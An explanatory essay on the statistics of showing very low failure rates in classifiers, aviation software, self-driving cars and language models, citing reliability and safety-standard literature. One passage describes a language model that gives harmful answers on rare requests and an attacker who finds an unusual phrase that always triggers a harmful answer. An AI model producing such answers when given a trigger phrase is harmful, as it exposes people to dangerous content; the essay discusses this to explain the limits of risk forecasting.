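| "At most 3% of inputs from this cell get a wrong answer" | Fresh test points and a cell fixed in advance | Measured bound |
| "At most 0.21% of patients who pass both checks get a wrong prediction" | Fresh patients, correct counts and thresholds fixed in advance | Measured bound |
| "The average error is at most 1.5% when half of all inputs fall in one cell" | Test points in every cell, known shares of use and unchanged inputs within cells | Measured bound for that pattern of use |
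| "The error at this input is at most 8%" | A measured cell bound and a known limit on how fast errors change | Bound under smoothness |
| "The classifier is about 20 points overconfident near this input" | Enough nearby labels and similar behaviour across them | Estimate under smoothness |
| "This input has a reliability score of 0.9" | A way to calculate the score | Ranking only |

A ranking can still help a hospital that has time to review only some predictions. The hospital can send the lowest-scoring cases to a doctor and count the errors she finds. It should also have her review a random sample of the high-scoring cases, so that it can put an upper limit on the errors the ranking misses.

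## How are very low error rates argued for when testing cannot show them?

Engineers argue for very low error rates by combining their test results with an assumption. They may start from a belief about how well the system was built, or assume that very rare failures follow the same pattern as less rare ones. Standards require evidence about design, testing and operating conditions, but rarely statistical proof of the error rate.

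By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about three billion independent test points without an error, 300,000 times the tester's 10,000. Checking one point per second, day and night, would take her about 95 years. A single error would raise the number of points needed to about 4.7 billion.

### The problem in aviation software

Aviation requires rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft. They calculate that a critical system at this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many such systems, they don't consider the limit unreasonable.

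Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, calculates how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

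Extrapolating from bugs already fixed does not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of a program's failure probability per input, which fell from 98% to 0.08% over six measurements as programmers removed bugs. The line predicts that the program will meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

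The expected test time is shorter when engineers can test a system much faster than people use it. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it falls to 1.3 years. Many classifiers can run this fast on stored inputs, but each answer also has to be checked for correctness, and for images a person usually has to do this.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with test results. With a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

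### Multiplying small probabilities

Another approach is to combine several systems that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose three programs vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is then about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be as high as 1%.

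Experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs can fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of images are foggy, and two classifiers each mislabel 10% of foggy images and no others. Each has an error rate of 0.1% over all images. If their errors were independent over all images, both would be wrong on one image in a million. But even if their errors are independent among the foggy images, both are wrong on 1% × 10% × 10% of all images, or one in 10,000.

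Testing cannot easily show whether programs fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence implies, but a test lasting 100 years would probably not show a joint failure.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

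| Claim to be shown at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row gives the distance at which a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover the distance for deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they release a car.

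Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars would take more than 12 years to drive the 275 million miles, but 10,000 cars would take only six weeks. A company can operate that many cars only after regulators have allowed them on the roads, so most of the evidence comes too late to inform that decision.

Driving records have since grown enough to answer some of these questions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published safety data covering 127 million miles up to September 2025. That distance is still too short to show that a fleet has as low a death rate as human drivers. Even if a fleet had driven that far without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human benchmark.

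The driving record is long enough to compare injury rates. If a fleet's true injury rate were half the human rate, about 27 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing that it was lower. But that result would apply only to the roads and conditions the fleet had driven in. Taxis that mostly use city streets face a different mix of risks from American drivers as a whole, so a fair comparison needs the injury rate of human drivers on the same streets.

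A long driving record also covers many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. To count miles driven by earlier versions, an analyst has to assume that the updates did not increase the failure rate.

### Starting from a stated belief

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing if engineers have good reason to expect a low failure rate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, and few people could justify one in that much detail. When failures are rare, the test data do little to correct a bad prior.

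In conservative Bayesian inference, as described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only her confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε, and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method then uses the one that gives the least support to her claim.

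Suppose she wants to claim that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Her confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

In the running example, suppose the tester was 90% confident before the test that the classifier's average error was at most 0.001%. She now wants to claim that it is at most 0.01%. A classifier with an error of 0.001% would pass all 10,000 tests with probability 90.5%, and one with an error of 0.01% would pass with probability 36.8%. Her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

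0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%.

Without the prior belief, those 10,000 correct answers support a limit of only 0.03%, and a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000. The 95.7% is a degree of belief about this classifier, unlike the confidence level of a held-out bound, and it is only as reliable as her prior belief.

If she had started out 50% confident, she would have needed about 33,000 correct answers to reach 95%, more than she would have needed without a prior. If she had started out 95% confident, she would have needed no test. The method also cannot raise her confidence in the target itself, because when p equals ε, the worst prior puts both possibilities at almost the same error rate, and no amount of successful testing can distinguish them.

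Prior confidence only modestly reduces the testing needed to support very low error rates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that detects unsafe driving. The assessor is 90% confident in advance that the monitor fails on at most about one decision in nine billion. By the formula above, she would still need about 840 million decisions without a failure to claim a rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence.

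### Where the belief comes from, and what one failure does to it

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simulations, on formal verification of simple safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about track records. They show that if we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded all n times, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify the 90% in the example, but the eight earlier products must be comparable, and someone must know that each met the target. For a target of one failure in billions of decisions, each of the eight would have needed the same enormous tests.

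The mathematics keeps the assessor from adding details she cannot defend, but it can't correct her if she says 90% when she should have said 60%. I think this is the main weakness of the approach.

A single error can remove most of the confidence she has gained. Suppose the tester assumed that no classifier could have an error rate below one in ten million, and the classifier makes its first error just after the 10,000 correct answers. Her worst-case confidence falls from 95.7% to about 2%, and she would need about 67,000 more correct answers to get back to 95%. If she had set the lowest possible rate at one in a billion, she would need about 113,000, because an error is more surprising from a classifier that almost never makes one. If she had allowed a rate of zero, no number of correct answers would get her back to 95%.

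Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor's confidence also depends on how much detail the failure records contain. A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If a log records one failure without its type, the assessor can regain her confidence after enough successes. If it records a false alarm, and she has assumed a minimum only for the total failure rate, her worst-case confidence drops permanently to zero. This is because her assumptions allow for the possibility that acceptable monitors fail only by missing dangers, in which case a monitor that raised a false alarm can't be acceptable. She can regain confidence if she instead assumes a minimum rate for each type of failure.

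Few assessors would hold such an extreme belief, and Salako and Muhammad do not say they should. They argue that the less detailed log supports a stronger claim only because it hides a difficulty. They also model decisions as independent, which they call an approximation at best, since a car's successive decisions often concern the same situation.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Some systems show warning signs before they fail. For example, a language model answers partly at random, so a request may have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer even if the model refuses it every time a tester tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each request in a small test and use the highest values to predict the risk of harmful answers over many more requests.

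The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. It converts each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q). For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

On such a line, −ln q is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 0.1%. Then −ln q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 2% for 100,000 and 5% for a million.

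Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 of these requests, then compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data instead of a line to the highest scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

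| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, though 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for a key term, the average error for the riskiest request was 0.17. The method also correctly predicted whether that request's probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

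These forecasts are useful, but they are not upper limits with a stated confidence level. The researchers acknowledge that ten scores make the line sensitive to chance, and that they did not study changes in the kinds of requests people make. They checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of requests in the test. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would cover a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

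A tail fit misleads when the worst failures have a different cause from the failures it was fitted to. Suppose that, in the example above, one request in a million contains an unusual phrase that always gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase, which would leave the forecast for the riskiest of a million requests at 5%. But a million requests have a 63% chance of including the phrase, and if they do, the true figure is 100%. An attacker who discovers the phrase will use it far more often than once in a million requests.

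The faulty patch in the square causes the same problem. A classifier that always gives the same answer at a given point is either right or wrong there, so a tester has no small error probability to measure. She could instead measure a continuous score, such as how strongly the classifier favours the correct colour. If that score fell gradually towards the patch, the lowest scores might reveal it, but if the score stayed high up to the edge and dropped sharply inside, the scores outside would not reveal it. The method therefore needs a regularity assumption, much like the smoothness assumptions used to extend results from labelled points to a region.

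### What standards ask for

Standards have long acknowledged that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ that Littlewood and Strigini cite explicitly excluded software faults. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its strictest safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

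In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, EASA asks developers to state quantified bounds on generalisation and check them on test data. These bounds apply to average error. With a realistic amount of data, neither a bound computed from training data nor a held-out test can establish an error rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

The concept paper also asks developers to define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and to show that their data represent it. For a camera that detects runways, these might include ranges of altitude, distance and visibility. With the domain defined, operators can recognize when a test result does not apply. But the average error depends on how often each condition occurs, which a list of ranges does not include. A classifier that fails mostly in light fog will do worse at an airport where light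 fog is more common than in the test data, even if every flight stays within the domain.

Standards for road vehicles, several of which Salako and Muhammad summarise, rely more on argument and process. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often it could arise and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous development and checking must be. ISO 21448 covers systems that can be dangerous even when no component is broken, such as a camera that works properly but fails to recognise a pedestrian. They give its aim as "avoiding unreasonable risk due to functional insufficiencies". ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence.

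"Unreasonable risk" is a judgement about whether the remaining danger is acceptable, not a bound on average, regional or pointwise error. A developer can argue that the danger is acceptable using test results, but also an analysis of known weaknesses, a backup system or a restriction on where the car may drive. The requirement can therefore be met even if nobody knows the car's failure rate to within a factor of ten.

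Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical version by Peter Bishop and colleagues, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation supports predictions further ahead. If nothing is known beforehand about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has driven 19 million miles without a serious failure a 95% chance of driving one million more without one.
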